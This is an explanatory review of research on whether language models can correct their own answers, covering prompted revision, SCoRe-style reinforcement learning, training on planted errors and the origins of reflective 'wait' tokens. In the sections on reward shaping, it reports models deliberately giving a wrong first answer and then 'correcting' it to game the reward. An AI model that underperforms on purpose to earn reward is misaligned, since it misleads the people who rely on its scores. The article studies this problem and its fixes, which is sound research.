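On SAT, DeepSeek V3.1 corrected 68% of its wrong answers and changed 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. On BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 20% of its wrong answers but changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones. Gains and losses would have cancelled out at 36%, so its accuracy fell slightly even though it had many errors to fix.

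Stav and colleagues then looked at what distinguishes the BBEH tasks on which revision helps. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, scored each of the 23 tasks for verifiability (how easily one can check a proposed answer) and for reasoning intensity. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with verifiability and 0.54 with reasoning intensity. Logic puzzles about who lives in which house gained 16.2 points, while movie recommendations, which scored low on both measures, lost 4.3 points. The pattern is much less dependable for individual models, as the correlation with verifiability was statistically significant in three of the five and that with reasoning intensity in two.

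The strongest models gained the least. Gemini Pro (version 3 on some benchmarks, 2.5 on others) gained between 1 and 3 points on SAT, BBEH and an expert-level exam. Stav and colleagues suggest that such models may have less room to improve, or may already correct themselves while reasoning. Lack of room can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Pro initially got 19% of the BBEH questions with open answers wrong, and revision fixed only about 9% of those errors, compared with 22% for DeepSeek V3.1.

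Revision can also make answers worse on tasks where no answer is simply right or wrong. In the study's version of the word game Codenames, the model must give a one-word clue that points to three target words but not to three decoys. When asked to review its clue, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed it 98.7% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues recommend treating such a high revision rate as a warning sign, but a high rate doesn't always accompany a lower score. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and its score went up.

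### Would another attempt have done as well?

Revision gives a model more text to reason in and another attempt at the problem, so higher accuracy afterward doesn't show that the checking helped. A fair control would use the same number of tokens on independent attempts. Stav and colleagues set the temperature to zero, compared revised answers only with first answers, and left sampling several answers to future work.

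Their first BBEH prompt requires a short answer in a fixed format, while the revision prompt adds that the model may think step by step. Part of the gain on BBEH may therefore come from ordinary chain of thought.

The SAT gains are stronger evidence of self-correction. DeepSeek V3.1 kept almost all of its right answers and replaced most of the wrong ones, so it could apparently tell them apart. If it had simply replaced each answer with a new attempt of the same quality, its accuracy would have stayed near 78.6%. In practice, a short program can check SAT assignments perfectly, so this task doesn't require a model. On Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level exam, the same model threw away 63% of its right answers, but its accuracy still rose from 13.5% to 20.0% because so many of its first answers were wrong. That looks more like answering the questions again than finding and fixing specific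 mistakes.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) supplies the missing control by comparing more elaborate methods with a majority vote that uses the same number of tokens, counting every token a method generates, including critiques. The vote samples several independent chains of thought and takes the most common answer. Mirzaei tested three open models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of two math benchmarks. The more elaborate method was reliably better than the vote in none of the 36 comparisons and reliably worse in ten, though only two of those ten results remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. The vote scored higher in all 18 comparisons in which the model inspected its own output. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a similar method that forces the model to reflect and retry still scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below the vote.

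One of Mirzaei's methods, Reflexion, retries only if the model marks its own answer as wrong. The smallest model marked all its answers as correct, so it never retried. Anyone looking only at the final scores could have concluded that reflection took little compute and was fairly effective.

These are small models without reasoning training, so the results may not carry over to stronger ones, though there is some similar evidence for reasoning models. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared majority voting with repeated revision on the 30 problems of a 2025 math competition, and voting did better. For revision, the instruction "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find problems and improve its answer. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected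 29.1%, so many of the corrections probably came from solving the problem again rather than from finding the error.

The best evidence for revision comes from Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*. They sampled eight solutions to each problem, put each solution through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and then took a vote. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 58.0% accuracy with this method, up from 29.4% with a vote on eight unrevised solutions. Three larger models gained between 2.6 and 6.6 points. But although both methods vote on eight solutions, the paper's procedure takes 104 model calls per question with revision and 8 without. The critique also contributed little, since the small model reached 55.6% without it. This supports revising several solutions before a vote if compute is plentiful, but it doesn't conflict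 with Mirzaei's finding about equal compute.

The case for revision is somewhat stronger for writing. In a study by Madaan and colleagues, people compared one refined ChatGPT output with four unrevised ones and preferred the refined output to all four. Majority voting also doesn't work for dialogue replies, because no two drafts are the same.

### Answers that the grader can't read

Some apparent corrections don't change the model's answer. A grading program has to find the final answer in the model's text, and it marks the response wrong if the text breaks off early or uses the wrong format. A revision may then count as a correction only because it states the answer where the program can find it.

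Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated these cases from real changes. When Qwen3.5-9B revised its answers to a set of multiple-choice academic questions, accuracy rose by 14.5 points, but changes between two readable answers accounted for only 0.8 points. When they kept the model's original reasoning but forced the model to end with one of the option letters, the gain from revision shrank to 5.3 points. That remaining gain might be real correction or a side effect of asking for the answer again.

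The same flaw can produce false losses. A 2-billion-parameter model lost 21.3 points on GSM8K with prompts that often caused revisions to break off early, but 1.7 points with better prompts. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, tested with long reasoning switched off, hardly ever changed a readable answer, except on short factual questions, where revision brought a small real gain.

Chen and colleagues give good reason to distrust reported effects of revision unless the researchers counted unreadable answers. Stav and colleagues excluded missing responses but don't report how many answers were unreadable, so part of their gains may come from revision making answers readable. The same may be true of part of the jump that Bilal and colleagues found in their smallest model.

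### More rounds

If one revision helps, it is natural to ask for another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extend the accounting to any number of rounds. They take two rates from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024): the chance of keeping a right answer, which is $1-b$, and the chance of fixing a wrong one, $f$. If both stay the same in every round, the accuracy after round $t$ is

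$$a_t=a_{t-1}(1-b)+(1-a_{t-1})f.$$

Accuracy stops changing when the answers fixed and the answers broken balance, which happens at

$$U=\frac{f}{f+b}.$$

Subtracting $U$ from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the distance to $U$ by $\alpha=1-b-f$. After $t$ rounds,

$$a_t=U-\alpha^t(U-a_0).$$

If revision fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones, $U$ is 85.7% and $\alpha$ is 0.65. A model that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 69%, 75% and then 79% over three rounds. A model that starts at 90% falls to 88.5% and then 87.5%. $U$ is an upper bound, as Yang and colleagues call it, only for models that start below it. The break-even condition for a single round is equivalent to $a_0 < U$.

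The formula predicts that final accuracy doesn't depend on initial accuracy, and that accuracy settles faster when $\alpha$ is small. If revision never turns a right answer into a wrong one, $U$ is 100%, and accuracy rises toward it even if the model rarely fixes an error. Researchers create this situation when they use the known answers to decide when to stop revising.

Putting the rates from the June 2026 study into the formula gives a $U$ of about 34% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on multiple-choice BBEH, so further rounds would change individual answers without improving its overall accuracy. For DeepSeek V3.1 on SAT, $U$ is about 99%, and a second revision should raise accuracy from 92.7% to about 97%. Stav and colleagues didn't test this.

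Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from one round and compared the predicted curve with five rounds of actual revision, using eight models and eight datasets. The curves agreed closely. They also supplied Llama-3-8B's first answers themselves, setting its initial accuracy at values from 0 to 100%, and its final accuracy was always about the same. However, their revision prompt only asked the question again, so the experiments test repeated attempts as much as checking.

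The assumption of constant rates is also doubtful when questions differ a lot in difficulty. Suppose 100 answers are wrong and the first revision fixes 30 of them. At a constant rate, the second revision should fix 21 of the remaining 70. But if those 70 questions are too hard for the model, the second revision will fix none.

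## How can reinforcement learning train a model to correct itself?

Asking a model to check its work can introduce as many errors as it fixes. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) instead tried to train models to correct themselves, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SCoRe, came out of Google DeepMind in September 2024, and much of the later work builds on it or uses it as a comparison.

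In SCoRe, a model makes two attempts at a problem. Between them, it receives a fixed instruction to correct any error in its first answer, beginning "There might be an error in the solution above". The instruction is the same whether the first answer is right or wrong, so this is intrinsic self-correction. During training, a program compares both answers with the known solution, but the model gets no such help when tested.

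The main experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash and MATH, a set of competition problems, with 500 held back for testing. Before training, the model got 52.6% right on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second.

### Why imitating corrections isn't enough

The simplest way to teach a behavior is supervised fine-tuning, which makes the text of given examples more probable. Kumar and colleagues built examples of corrections from the model's own outputs in two ways. For STaR, they sampled pairs of attempts, trained on the pairs that went from wrong to right, and ran this cycle three times. For Pair-SFT, they joined a wrong answer to a right answer that the model had given separately to the same problem. They also tried adding pairs with two right answers to each dataset. As before, "fixed" and "broken" are percentages of all questions.

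| Training | First answer | Second answer | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with right-to-right pairs | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

STaR made the model change right answers to wrong ones more often, which isn't surprising, since all its training examples replace the first answer. Adding pairs with two right answers prevented most of these errors but also halved the model's corrections of wrong answers. When the same kind of pairs were added to Pair-SFT, the model didn't change a wrong answer to a right one, or the reverse, on any of the 500 problems. Kumar and colleagues call this "behavior collapse", in which the model learns to give a good first answer and then changes little or nothing.

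The other failure is distribution shift. The training examples contain mistakes the model made before training, but its mistakes change as it trains. Kumar and colleagues found that, over the course of training, a Pair-SFT model got better at correcting the original model's first attempts but worse at correcting its own current ones. With code, Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success rate at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the trained model revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

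### Why plain reinforcement learning collapses too

Reinforcement learning removes the distribution shift because the model practices on the mistakes it is making at that point in training. Kumar and colleagues first tried rewarding only a correct second answer. Both answers became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon almost stopped changing its answer.

A model can earn the same reward on the training problems by improving its first answer or by getting the answer right at once and repeating it, so training may not teach it to correct itself. The same network writes both attempts, so training that improves the second answer tends to improve the first as well, even though the first earns no reward.

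In the earlier apple problem, the right answer is 9 and the tempting wrong one is 27. Suppose the model's samples are all either "27, then 27" or "9, then 9." Only the second kind earns a reward, so training makes 9 more probable on both attempts. Training never reinforces "27, then 9" because the model never produces it.

### The two stages of SCoRe

SCoRe's first stage tries to separate the two attempts. It rewards the second answer and penalizes the model for changing how it writes the first:

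$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(y_2)-\beta_2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_1)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_1)\big)\right].$$

Here $x_1$ is the problem, $y_2$ is the second answer, $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from the original model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. On MATH, $\beta_2$ was 0.1, ten times the weight of the KL penalty that SCoRe applies throughout. The first attempts therefore stay about as accurate as they were, and the model can increase its reward only by changing its second attempts.

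The second stage rewards both attempts:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big(r(y_i)-\beta_1\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_i)\big)\Big)\right],$$

where $x_2$ consists of the problem, the first answer and the instruction to look again. On its own, this objective would still allow the model to collapse into repeating itself. Kumar and colleagues therefore add a bonus to the reward for the second answer:

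$$\alpha\,\big(r(y_2)-r(y_1)\big).$$

The bonus is positive when the model fixes an answer, negative when it breaks one, and zero otherwise. Adding terms like this to the reward to steer what a model learns is called reward shaping.

### Could failing on purpose pay?

With $\alpha=2$, the four possible outcomes earn the following rewards. (Kumar and colleagues used $\alpha=10$.)

| First answer, second answer | Reward for the first | Reward for the second, with bonus | Total |
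|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right | 0 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 |
| Right, right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 |

A model that knows the answer can earn a higher total by getting it wrong first and then "correcting" it (3 points) than by getting it right both times (2 points). With $\alpha=10$, the totals would be 11 and 2.

SCoRe avoids this by crediting each attempt only with its own reward, a detail given in the paper's appendix. The tokens of the first attempt get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever happens later, so failing on purpose only lowers their reward. This means that the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much a later reward counts toward earlier actions, is zero.

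Kumar and colleagues also tried $\gamma=0.8$ with $\alpha=1$, and the model again collapsed into repeating its answers. Deliberately failing the first attempt wouldn't have increased its reward there either. A wrong answer followed by a right one would have given the first attempt a credit of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, compared with 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 for two right answers. If the model can always produce the right answer on the second attempt, failing first increases this credit when $\gamma\alpha$ is greater than 1. They don't report testing such a combination.

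When credit is assigned this way, the bonus mainly makes the second answer count $1+\alpha$ times as much, relative to the first answer and to the KL penalty (eleven times with $\alpha=10$), though Kumar and colleagues describe it as a reward for progress. In the table, a right second answer earns 3 points more than a wrong one whether the first answer was wrong (3 against 0) or right (1 against −2). The first reward is already settled when the second attempt begins, so subtracting it doesn't change, on average, which second answers training favors.

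A model can learn to fail on purpose when a single reward covers both answers. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images and text to write a first answer, a marker and a second answer in one response. They tried giving the whole response a reward of 1 for wrong-then-right, 0.75 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong ones and −0.25 for right-then-wrong. After about 200 training steps, the model began to exploit the difference between 1 and 0.75. In one problem, the ratio of two line lengths is 2:5 and the longer line is 25. The model calculated that the shorter line is 10, double-checked this and wrote that the correct answer was option B. It then gave D as its first answer and B after the marker, which earned the full reward. Training became unstable, and the model's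 reasoning eventually got worse overall.

Ding and colleagues fixed this by controlling which tokens receive credit. At first, they trained only the second answer and kept the first close to what the original model would produce, much as SCoRe does. Later they trained the first answer too, but only in responses where both answers were right or both were wrong, so a deliberately wrong first answer receives no credit when the second corrects it.

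They also dealt with a shortage of corrections to learn from. Even with a prompt that encouraged self-correction, fewer than 1% of responses during training went from wrong to right. They therefore took eight responses to each problem, recombined their first and second halves into 64 pairs, and chose training examples from these, favoring pairs that went from wrong to right. The final model averaged 71.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 68.6% when they recombined halves at random and 67.4% without recombination. The best ordinary reinforcement learning run reached 70.7%. That one-point lead is hard to attribute, because only the final model had first trained on 10,000 examples with second answers written by a larger model.

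### What SCoRe achieved

The next table gives Kumar and colleagues' results on the 500 MATH problems, including versions of SCoRe with one part removed or replaced.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on one attempt | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
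| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| SCoRe with STaR in the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

The 15.6% improvement in self-correction that the paper's abstract reports for SCoRe is the change in the last column, from −11.2 to +4.4 points, not a gain in accuracy. The share of all answers that the model changed from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, which accounts for 14.4 of the 15.6 points. The share that it changed from wrong to right rose from 4.6% to 5.8%, which accounts for the other 1.2. SCoRe mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone, which plain Pair-SFT had also done to a lesser degree.

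Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no practice at correcting, had already closed 8.8 points of the gap, and it produced the best first answers, at 61.8%. Someone choosing between the two models would compare that figure with SCoRe's final 64.4%, which is 13 more problems out of 500 but takes a second attempt. The differences in the ablations are similarly small. Removing the first stage or the bonus loses 9 to 15 right answers at the second attempt, and the paper gives no error bars. Still, every version of SCoRe improves between attempts, which neither the original model nor the one trained on single attempts does.

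A model can use an extra attempt to correct a solution or to produce another independent one for a majority vote. Kumar and colleagues compared these uses in a model trained to correct itself, with a budget of 32 solutions per problem. A majority vote over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 solutions, each corrected once, raised it by 10.5. In Mirzaei's later tests of small models without such training, voting did better than revision. So training can make revision the better use of extra attempts, at least when the budget is counted in solutions rather than tokens.

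The evidence that the model actually fixes wrong answers is stronger in code. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short Python exercises and tested it on another, HumanEval, without showing it the test cases. Before training, accuracy rose from 53.7% on the first attempt to 56.7% on the second. After training with SCoRe, it rose from 52.4% to 64.6%. The share of answers that changed from wrong to right nearly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.2%, and the share that changed from right to wrong fell from 4.9% to 3.0%. First answers did not improve, so the entire gain came from the second attempt. Kumar and colleagues ran their ablations only on MATH, so it isn't known how well ordinary reinforcement learning would have done on the code problems.

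They trained the model for only one round of correction, which they attributed to infrastructure. When they let it continue for ten attempts on MATH, accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off. The rates at which the model corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones evidently changed after the first revision, because if they had stayed constant, the formula of Yang and colleagues would put accuracy on the tenth attempt at about 81%.

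### Other ways to reward a correction

Several later methods change what the model has to do before it revises. *PAG* (2025) describes one in which the same model acts as policy and verifier. It first judges its own answer and writes a new one only if it finds an error. This is meant to prevent collapse without SCoRe's two stages, since a model that has judged its answer right doesn't have to write a second attempt. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) also alternates solutions with checks. Before reinforcement learning starts, it uses a variant of Pair-SFT to teach the format, which is a more modest task than the self-correction that imitation failed to teach in 2024.

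*ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) collects a model's wrong solutions during ordinary reinforcement learning. Every five training steps, it shows the model some of these, tells it that they are wrong, and asks for an analysis and a corrected solution. If the new answer is right, it rewards only the tokens of the analysis. Two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, averaged 64.8% and 77.8% on five math benchmarks, compared with 62.5% and 76.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning. But the method also filters out problems that are too easy or too hard, and removing this filter lowered the scores by 1.1 and 1.2 points, so the correction training explains little of the larger model's 1.4-point gain. The benchmarks score ordinary answers, so they test whether practice at correcting makes a model better at solving problems, not whether it corrects itself without being told that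 it failed.

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026), the model answers a question, argues against its answer in a separate context, rules on whether the objection is valid, and answers again. It earns a reward for each correct answer and 0.4 for a correct ruling, and it loses 0.5 for giving up a correct answer or rejecting a valid objection. Here too, one reward covers both answers, and Abbasloo and Cheng had seen models in their own code give wrong first answers to exploit this. Under the final rule, a model that first answers wrongly can earn at most 2.4 points, the same as it earns for keeping a correct answer and ruling correctly. First answers became more accurate during training, from 53.3% to 55.6% on average for Qwen3-8B, so there is no sign that the model was getting them wrong on purpose.

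They also trained models with SCoRe on the same data, which raised the accuracy of first answers about as much. To test judgment separately, they gave every model the same first answers, each with an objection from Gemini-3.8-flash. When the answer was right and the objection wrong, the SCoRe version of Qwen3-8B kept the answer 26.9% of the time, compared with 30.6% before training and 78.0% for the model trained to argue with itself. But the model trained to argue with itself also accepted fewer valid objections, 73.4% compared with 97.0% before training.

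This is a harsh test of SCoRe, because SCoRe trains a model to respond to a neutral instruction rather than a counterargument. Abbasloo and Cheng also trained for only 250 steps, whereas Kumar and colleagues used 3,000 on MATH. Even so, the result suggests that a model trained to keep its correct answers in one situation may still abandon them in another.

### Training on planted mistakes

Reinforcement learning is expensive, so it would be convenient if better examples were enough to make imitation work. Self-driving car engineers have had some success with a similar idea. They randomly shift the camera's position during training and teach the system to steer back into its lane.

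In December 2025, Wu, Kapur and colleagues tried this with chains of thought in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They took correct solutions and replaced some of the steps, each with a wrong version, the words "Ah! I made a mistake," and the right version. In one multiplication, the planted step adds 9,872 and 86,380 to get 106,252, and the correction gives 96,252. One in five solutions contained one to four planted errors. Training skipped the wrong steps, so the models learned to predict the admission and the correction but not to make the mistake.

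The tasks were four-digit multiplication and small 4 × 4 sudokus, and the three models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on correct solutions only. Training with planted errors raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points. On sudoku, it raised accuracy by roughly 10 points for two models and made no difference for the third.

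The planted mistakes were realistic. Wu and colleagues collected 100 faulty multiplications from each of the twins and used their error generator to produce 10,000 candidate errors for each. At least 95% of the real mistakes exactly matched one of the candidates. The trained models still missed real mistakes that they could catch when planted.

| Model and task | Planted mistakes noticed | Real mistakes noticed |
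|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Noticing a mistake didn't guarantee a correction either. In the last row, the model corrected 99% of the planted mistakes but only 40% of the real ones. In a quarter of the failures, it wrote the same wrong step again.

A plausible explanation is that a planted mistake is a step the model would probably not have written, so the model can learn to flag unlikely steps without checking the arithmetic. A real mistake was the most probable next step for a nearly identical model, so the model wouldn't flag it. This would also explain why the model repeats the mistake after announcing an error.

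The experiment strengthens the earlier finding about distribution shift by showing that covering the right kinds of mistakes isn't enough if they occur in the wrong places. It is weaker evidence for Wu and colleagues' suggestion that reinforcement learning is uniquely effective, since they didn't train any models with it. The "real" mistakes also came from the twins, not the tested models, and much larger models might generalize better.

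### Correcting one step at a time

SCoRe judges whole answers, which gives the model no information about where a solution went wrong. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (August 2026) describes a method that trains on single steps. It uses preference pairs, making one continuation in each pair more probable and the other less probable.

In the first stage, the model sees a correct partial solution and learns to prefer a correct next step to a wrong one. In the second stage, the partial solution ends in a wrong step. The preferred continuation is a phrase such as "Wait, something seems off," followed by the correct step, and the rejected one continues from the mistake. A variant adds an explanation of the error, written by GPT-4o. The first stage used 10,000 pairs and the second used 8,416.

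The paper calls this reinforcement learning, but the pairs come from a fixed dataset, so the model never trains on its current mistakes. Distribution shift is therefore a risk here too. The researchers trained seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average gain over the untrained models, in percentage points.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.9 | 0.3 |
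| Both stages | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Both stages, with explanations | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The stage that teaches correction adds only 0.2 points on MATH and 0.4 on GSM8K, or about half a point on each with explanations. The largest gain in the study was 10.9 points, for a math-specialized model on a Chinese university entrance exam, but the first stage alone had already produced a gain of 9.6 points.

In one of the paper's examples, a 7-billion-parameter model could detect its error before training but could fix it only after training. The problem gives a custodian five 8-hour days to clean 80 classrooms at 15 minutes each, and asks what percentage of the working day goes to cleaning. Before training, the model divided the total cleaning time by a single day and got 250%. It wrote that this was impossible and that there must be a mistake, but then kept repeating the same calculation. After training, it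 also got 250% and twice identified the wrong step as the mistake, but then accounted for all five days and got 50%.

Flagging more errors doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.4% on MATH before being trained to correct itself. After training with two earlier self-correction methods, it flagged 50 to 55% of its wrong steps, but its accuracy fell below 49%. With the new method, it flagged 33 to 36% and scored 51 to 52%.

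Correction training also seems to require basic competence at the task. Without the first stage, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.1% on MATH after training, slightly below its original 53.9%. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, report a similar result for Korean, in which many models reason less well than in English. They applied ordinary reinforcement learning to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then gave each one 100 problems from each of two Korean math sets, along with its own earlier wrong solutions. The models corrected 10% or fewer of these solutions in five of the six combinations of model and problem set. The exception was Qwen3-8B on the harder set, where it corrected 29%, compared with 2% on the easier set. It was the only one of the three models already optimized for reasoning.

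## Does reinforcement learning create reflection or inherit it?

SCoRe rewards a model for revising well. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had begun to re-examine its own work even though the training rewarded only right answers in the right format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes this reflection to reinforcement learning, but critics soon replied that the model had picked up the habit earlier, from its pretraining text.

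### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. V3-Base is a base model, meaning that it had only been pretrained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. DeepSeek's team applied reinforcement learning directly to this base model, an approach researchers call zero-RL. They skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried.

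The model received a fixed prompt to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program gave one reward for a correct math answer or working code, and another for using the tags. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions, with 16 sampled outputs per question. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each output against the others sampled for the same question. With $G$ outputs and rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is

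$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If two of eight outputs are right, and the reward for format is ignored, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. A right output then scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and a wrong one scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. If only one output were right, it would score about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success especially strongly.

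Training then maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of output $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clipping removes the incentive to make a right output more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as probable in one round, which keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model.

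This training does not reward reflection directly, but it will make reflection more common if outputs that contain it are correct more often than the others in their group.

### The aha moment

The best-known output from an intermediate version of R1-Zero concerns the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After several lines of algebra, the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. DeepSeek's researchers said this was an aha moment for them too, and wrote that a model with the right incentives "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies."

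They also counted uses of ten reflective words, such as "wait," "mistake" and "check," and found that the total rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

The printed excerpt and word counts are good evidence that DeepSeek's model wrote more reflective text, but much weaker evidence that it had learned to correct itself. The excerpt ends before the model reaches an answer, and its new attempt begins by squaring both sides, exactly as the old one did. The word counts aren't adjusted for output length, which grew a great deal over the same period. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum output length at step 8,200, close to when "wait" became common, so the higher limit may partly explain the change.

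The growth in length may also be an artifact of the training objective. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that GRPO as originally published divides each output's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong output with an advantage of −0.58 then receives a penalty of 0.00058 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only a tenth of that if it has 10,000. This favors long wrong answers over short ones. When they removed the division, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer.

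### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 competition problems, using DeepSeek's prompt. The base model already wrote "Aha!", "wait" and suggestions to verify the problem. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model, but its reflective answers weren't necessarily more accurate.

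This is less surprising given what DeepSeek trained on. DeepSeek reports in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* that the pretraining text contained many reasoning traces (written-out chains of thought), and that some of the web pages held answers generated by OpenAI's models. So reinforcement learning could have made reflection more frequent in R1-Zero without having to create it.

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (April 2025), the company Essential AI tested whether pretraining produces the ability to correct errors as well as the vocabulary for doing so. The researchers used 40 checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2, a family of open models, from various points in pretraining. They gave each checkpoint a question and a chain of thought that led to a wrong answer, followed by "Wait,". In some tests another model had planted the mistakes, and in others the chain came from the models'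 own failed attempts.

Across six datasets, the models explicitly reflected at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of dataset and checkpoint when the errors were planted, and in 154 when the errors were their own. Accuracy also rose with the amount of pretraining, and its average correlation with the logarithm of computing power was 0.76.

One instance of reflection per combination is a low bar. The study also counts every correct final answer as reflection, even if the model never mentions an error and a fresh attempt happens to succeed. Because every chain was wrong, the experiment could not measure how often the models would change a correct answer to a wrong one. It shows that base models can sometimes recover from an error when something prompts them to continue, but not that they would check for errors at the right times.

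### Where "wait" comes from

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They sampled answers to the MATH-500 problems and counted every spelling of the word. They treated a model as lacking the word if it occurred less than once per 20,000 tokens.

Their main test covers 18 zero-RL runs that started from nine base models without the word, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 trained models stayed below the threshold. In their own runs, other reflective openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" didn't replace it either.

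Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, by contrast, introduced "wait" in 13 of 14 models whose bases lacked it, and the median rate in this group was 3.54 per 1,000 tokens. The exception, an Nvidia model, begins sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. Two descendants of Qwen2.5-32B show the difference. One went through zero-RL, reached 91.4% accuracy and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. The other learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, reached 89.5% and wrote it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens.

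The accuracy gains overstate how much better the models became at reasoning. The base model behind the 91.4% result scored 10.8% with that run's prompt, but 35.8% in the comparison with the model trained on traces. Liu and colleagues found a larger gap between prompts in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 0% on MATH-500 with DeepSeek's prompt and 69% with the bare question. Zero-RL therefore partly teaches models to answer in the expected format. This doesn't weaken the finding about "wait," since the models still reached high accuracy without it.

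OLMo-3, a later open family, has public checkpoints from every stage, so Kou and colleagues could date the word's arrival.

| Stage of OLMo-3 7B | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| Mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| Finished base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| After zero-RL | 84.9% | 12.68 |

OLMo-3's mid-training, a later phase of pretraining on more selective data, included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then increased the model's use of "wait", which was already common. It also made the word's form less regular, with "Wait," (capitalized and followed by a comma) giving way to looser uses and chains such as "Wait, wait."

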